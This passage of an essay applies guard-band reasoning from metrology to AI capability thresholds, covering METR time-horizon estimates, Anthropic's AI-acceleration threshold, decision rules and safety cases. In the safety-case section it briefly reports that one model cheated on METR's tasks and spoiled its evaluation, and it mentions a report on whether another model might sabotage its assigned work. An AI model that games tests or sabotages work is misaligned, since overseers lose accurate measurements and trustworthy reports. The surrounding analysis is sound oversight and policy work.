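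The alternative is a guard band, a gap between the two limits. The guide gives the example of a factory whose resistors must be between 1,499.8 and 1,500.2 ohms. Of every 100 it makes, 90 meet the specification. The inspection meter has a standard uncertainty of 0.04 ohms, so the factory accepts only readings at least 0.02 ohms inside each limit. It ships 84 resistors, one of them bad, and rejects 16, seven of them good. A wider guard band would reject more bad resistors but also more good ones. Only a better meter or a better manufacturing process could reduce both kinds of mistake.

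Drink-driving law puts the guard band on the other side, above the limit. In England and Wales the limit is 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath, but the police don't normally prosecute below 40. They take two breath samples and use the lower reading. Until 2015, a driver with a borderline reading, 50 or less, could ask for a blood or urine test instead.

JCGM 106 works through a similar calculation for speeding. If a radar gun has a standard uncertainty of 2 percent, and the police want to be 99.9 percent sure that a driver exceeded 100 kilometres an hour, they should issue tickets only for readings of 107 or more. A driver whose true speed was 103 will nearly always escape. Punishing an innocent driver is worse than missing one who was slightly over the limit, so the police give drivers the benefit of the doubt, unlike the factory, which rejects doubtful resistors.

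### An eight-hour limit for AI

A law might require developers to arrange outside testing before they release any model with a 50 percent time horizon above eight hours, or 480 minutes. In January 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 170 to 729. Although the estimate is well below the limit, the interval includes values above it.

As in the uncertainty budget for Opus 4.6, natural logarithms turn factors into distances. On a bell curve, a 95 percent interval is 3.92 standard uncertainties wide, so the standard uncertainty is:

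u = (ln 729 − ln 170) / 3.92 ≈ 0.37

The limit is ln 480 − ln 320 = 0.41 above the estimate, or about 1.09 standard uncertainties. About 14 percent of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so a regulator who passed Opus 4.5 with the test as the only evidence would have about a 14 percent chance of being wrong. METR's interval is wider above the estimate than below it, and using only the upper side raises that chance to 17 percent.

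A more cautious regulator might accept a risk of only 5 percent. That corresponds to 1.645 standard uncertainties, so the acceptance limit is:

A = 480 × e^(−1.645 × 0.37) ≈ 261 minutes

To pass, a model would need a measured time horizon below about 4 hours 20 minutes. Opus 4.5 would fail, and GPT-5, at 3 hours 34 minutes, would pass. The guard band between that limit and eight hours spans 0.88 doublings. At the latest pace that Kinniment and colleagues report, one doubling every 3.6 months, the best models cross it in about three months. Under the 5 percent rule, a developer at the frontier therefore has to start outside testing about three months before its models really reach eight hours.

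If the regulator instead gave developers the benefit of the doubt, as the police do with drivers, the law would apply only to models that measured above about 14 hours 45 minutes. Between 4 hours 20 minutes and 14 hours 45 minutes, the test can't show with 95 percent confidence whether a model is above or below the threshold. The leading models would spend more than six months in that range.

A more precise test shrinks it. The table applies the same calculation to Opus 4.5 with different uncertainties. In the third row, the interval is 14 percent wider, which is the effect ErnestScribbler found from including the random errors in human times. The last row is hypothetical.

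| Test | Estimate in minutes | Standard uncertainty (log) | Chance of being above 8 hours | Highest reading that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's old suite | 289 | 0.62 | 21% | 2 h 52 min |
| METR's January 2026 suite | 320 | 0.37 | 14% | 4 h 21 min |
| January suite, interval 14% wider | 320 | 0.42 | 17% | 3 h 59 min |
| January suite, uncertainty halved | 320 | 0.19 | 1.5% | 5 h 54 min |

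The long tasks added to the January suite raised the highest passing reading by an hour and a half. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities by AI scientists from many countries, argues more generally that better measurement permits smaller safety margins in AI safety. Developers therefore have a reason to want better tests, since Opus 4.5 would pass with the same 320 minutes if the uncertainty were half as large. But halving the random error would take about four times as many independent tasks.

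A guard band also protects only against errors the tester has included in the uncertainty. METR ignores failed human attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that counting them raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. That would put Opus 4.5's horizon between 6 hours 50 minutes and 7 hours 50 minutes, and raise the chance that it is over the limit to between 33 and 48 percent. METR's March correction lowered the estimate to about 4.9 hours, which reduces the chance to 9 percent. The same test runs can therefore give a chance from 9 to 48 percent, depending on how the tester analyses them.

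The problem is worse for stronger models. In the budget for Opus 4.6, the standard uncertainty on the upper side was 1.03. A reading that uncertain would have to be below an hour and a half to pass an eight-hour limit. Readings that low usually have narrower intervals, so a regulator would calculate the guard band for each model separately. Even so, a limit set where the suite has few tasks needs a margin so wide that the limit loses much of its meaning.

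### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic's own safety policy has a threshold that depends on a measurement. The company calls it "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
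2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating that research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

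METR staff also worked at Anthropic from August to October, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures from their assessment, which came out on 5 November. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

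Other ways of analysing the index gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for that lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, while the internal ones show a lasting acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

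Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had just told investors in a prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the next two documents. On 9 November, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 stated that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about one model and the prospectus is about where the company's research is heading.

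With a decision rule, the figure of 1.9 would have had a clear consequence. Its standard uncertainty in natural logarithms is about 0.16, which gives a chance of just under 40 percent that the true factor is above two. Three possible rules give these results:

| Rule | Estimate at which Anthropic counts as having crossed | Result for 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the estimate with 2 | 2.0 | Not crossed |
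| Crossed unless 95 percent sure that the factor is below 2 | 1.54 | Crossed |
| Not crossed until 95 percent sure that the factor is above 2 | 2.60 | Not crossed |

The second rule would have ruled out "not yet" in August. Being 95 percent sure that a factor measured at 1.97 is really below two requires a standard uncertainty of less than 1 percent, and nobody measures AI progress that precisely. Under the other two rules, "not yet" was a correct report of the measurement, and readers would have known there was still a large chance that the true factor was not below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed this early-warning line.

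A rule for handling uncertainty would still not have settled which quantity to measure. METR's baseline was the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and AP (2026) reported the result as a comparison with a year ago. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If AI was already making research 10 percent faster during METR's baseline period, the factor over a baseline without AI is 2.1 instead of 1.9. If progress in some earlier period was 10 percent faster than in METR's baseline period, the factor falls to 1.7.

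The second condition is similarly unclear. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If AI has to double the pace by itself, 80 percent of the extra 0.9 gives a factor of only about 1.7. If the total pace has to double and AI only has to be a plausible main cause, 80 percent is more than enough for AI to qualify as that cause. Cotra's summary of the policy supports the second interpretation.

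The number also depends on which quantity one chooses to double. Cotra treats capability as the product of better methods and training compute. If compute grows at its old pace, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve. Researchers' productivity would have crossed a threshold of two long before capability did, and measurement error would leave much less room to dispute the crossing.

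Outsiders can check this arithmetic but not most of the evidence behind METR's judgment. According to Cotra, Anthropic's redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Readers can't tell whether the full evidence would move the estimate clearly above two or leave it where it is. A decision rule would solve that only if it also gave an independent body the right to see all the evidence and announce the result.

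### What a rule has to settle

A regulator first has to decide who bears the doubt, and a simple calculation shows what the choice implies. Let p be the chance that the model is over the limit, and let a wrong pass do k times as much harm as a wrong fail. Failing the model is the cheaper choice on average when:

p > 1/(1 + k)

A 5 percent rule implies that a wrong pass is 19 times as harmful as a wrong fail. Opus 4.5 has a 14 percent chance of being above the limit, so its break-even value of k is about six. Existing AI laws mostly require disclosure, testing and reporting above their compute thresholds, so a wrong fail delays the developer and costs it money, while a wrong pass could leave a dangerous model unexamined. This favours counting doubt against the developer. If the law banned models above the limit, a wrong fail would be far more harmful, and the regulator would need a better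 reason to act on a 14 percent chance.

The choice also affects who will pay for better tests. If doubt counts against developers, an imprecise test makes them fail earlier, so they gain from funding more tasks and more human baselines. They have less reason to fund these if doubt counts in their favour, because an imprecise test then protects them.

Repeated tests need a rule as well. A model whose true horizon is exactly eight hours has a 5 percent chance of measuring below the acceptance limit. A developer who could commission five independent tests and submit the lowest result would have a 23 percent chance of passing. The police in England use the lower of two readings, but they take exactly two. An AI rule could likewise fix the number of tests in advance and require the developer to report all of them.

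Several measures may be better than one, particularly when the danger depends on skills that a single measure misses. For instance, a long time horizon is weak evidence of skill at choosing a new research direction, which Newsroom America lists as work where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. But the regulator has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose three independent measures each have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If any one of them can trigger the rule, a model that is actually below all three limits has a 14 percent chance of failing. If the rule requires all three results to be over their limits, false alarms become very rare, but a model that is dangerous in only one respect will pass.

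The protection a guard band gives also depends on where the limit sits on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a small improvement would carry a model across a guard band of one doubling in that range. Their curve is close to straight around eight hours, so a guard band there gives more protection.

Each new model needs its own measurement, but a model can also become more capable after release if someone builds a better scaffold for it. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy addressed this by requiring a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. At one doubling every 3.6 months, horizons become about three times as long in six months, nearly twice the width of the guard band in the eight-hour example. Quarterly tests would fit the guard band better. Growth this fast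 is also a problem for deeper investigations. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, long enough for the best time horizons to grow by about 60 percent.

Estimates of the pace of progress also become outdated quickly. According to Mowshowitz, the Claude Opus 5.5 system card put Anthropic's acceleration at 1.5 or more about six weeks before his article, and a later system card for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7. Adding recent internal models then raised the estimate to 1.9. A rule for a threshold like Anthropic's would need a cutoff date for the data. Otherwise, the company could wait for the next model whenever the current estimate was inconvenient.

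The unit will also change. METR's revisions in January and March first raised and then lowered the figure for Opus 4.5. If a law refers to METR's time horizon without naming a version, a private organisation can change whom the law covers by fixing a fault in its software. Naming one fixed version of the suite avoids this, but that version will eventually saturate.

A regulator could tie the limit to a preserved model, much as WHO ties each new batch of insulin standard to the old one. The eight-hour limit is 1.5 times the January figure for Opus 4.5. The March correction lowered that figure to 4.9 hours, so the equivalent limit would be about 7 hours 20 minutes. The regulator would publish the new limit, state when it takes effect, and leave earlier decisions in place until then. This works well only for models of similar strength to the reference, because METR's January revision changed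 the figures for different models by very different amounts.

### Written judgment instead of a number

Some specialists would rather rely on a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of British offshore oil platforms have had to submit one to the regulator since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha fire of 1988, which killed 167 people. Each operator identifies what could go wrong on its platform and explains why its precautions are adequate, which no single number for platform danger could do.

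The argument applies well to AI. Two models with the same time horizon can pose very different risks if one has strong safeguards and anyone can download and modify the other. A written case can also use evidence that doesn't fit on a scale. METR relied on such evidence for GPT-5.6 Sol when cheating prevented a robust estimate of the model's time horizon. METR also based its conclusions at Anthropic on much more than the index.

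Developers write their own safety cases, and a long argument can hide a weak step more easily than a number can. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey on model use. METR thought the results were of little use for judging the overall level of risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Earlier METR research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic's argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. METR described something close to this at Anthropic nine months later.

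Outside review can work when the reviewer sees the whole case. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work people give it. METR (2026) criticised some parts but found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly. But such reviews depend on the developer's cooperation, and their conclusions are hard to compare between companies, because two developers can each argue persuasively that their model is safe enough while using different standards for what is safe enough.

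A developer is more likely to act on a particular date if the threshold is a number, because without one it can keep finding reasons why the evidence isn't yet conclusive. Anthropic's threshold had a number but no public rule for handling uncertainty, which made the "not yet" in August possible.

The two approaches can be combined if the regulator uses the number only to decide who has to write a safety case and when. In the eight-hour example, a model that measured above 4 hours 20 minutes would need a full written case, which an independent reviewer with access to all the evidence would judge. If a model failed the test but was really below the limit, its developer would only have to write a document and go through some weeks of review, so the regulator could use the wide guard band that current tests require. If crossing the limit meant halting a training run or withdrawing a product,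 the same guard band would lead to that outcome for many models that are really below the limit, so the regulator would need a second, more precise measurement or a reviewed safety case before acting.
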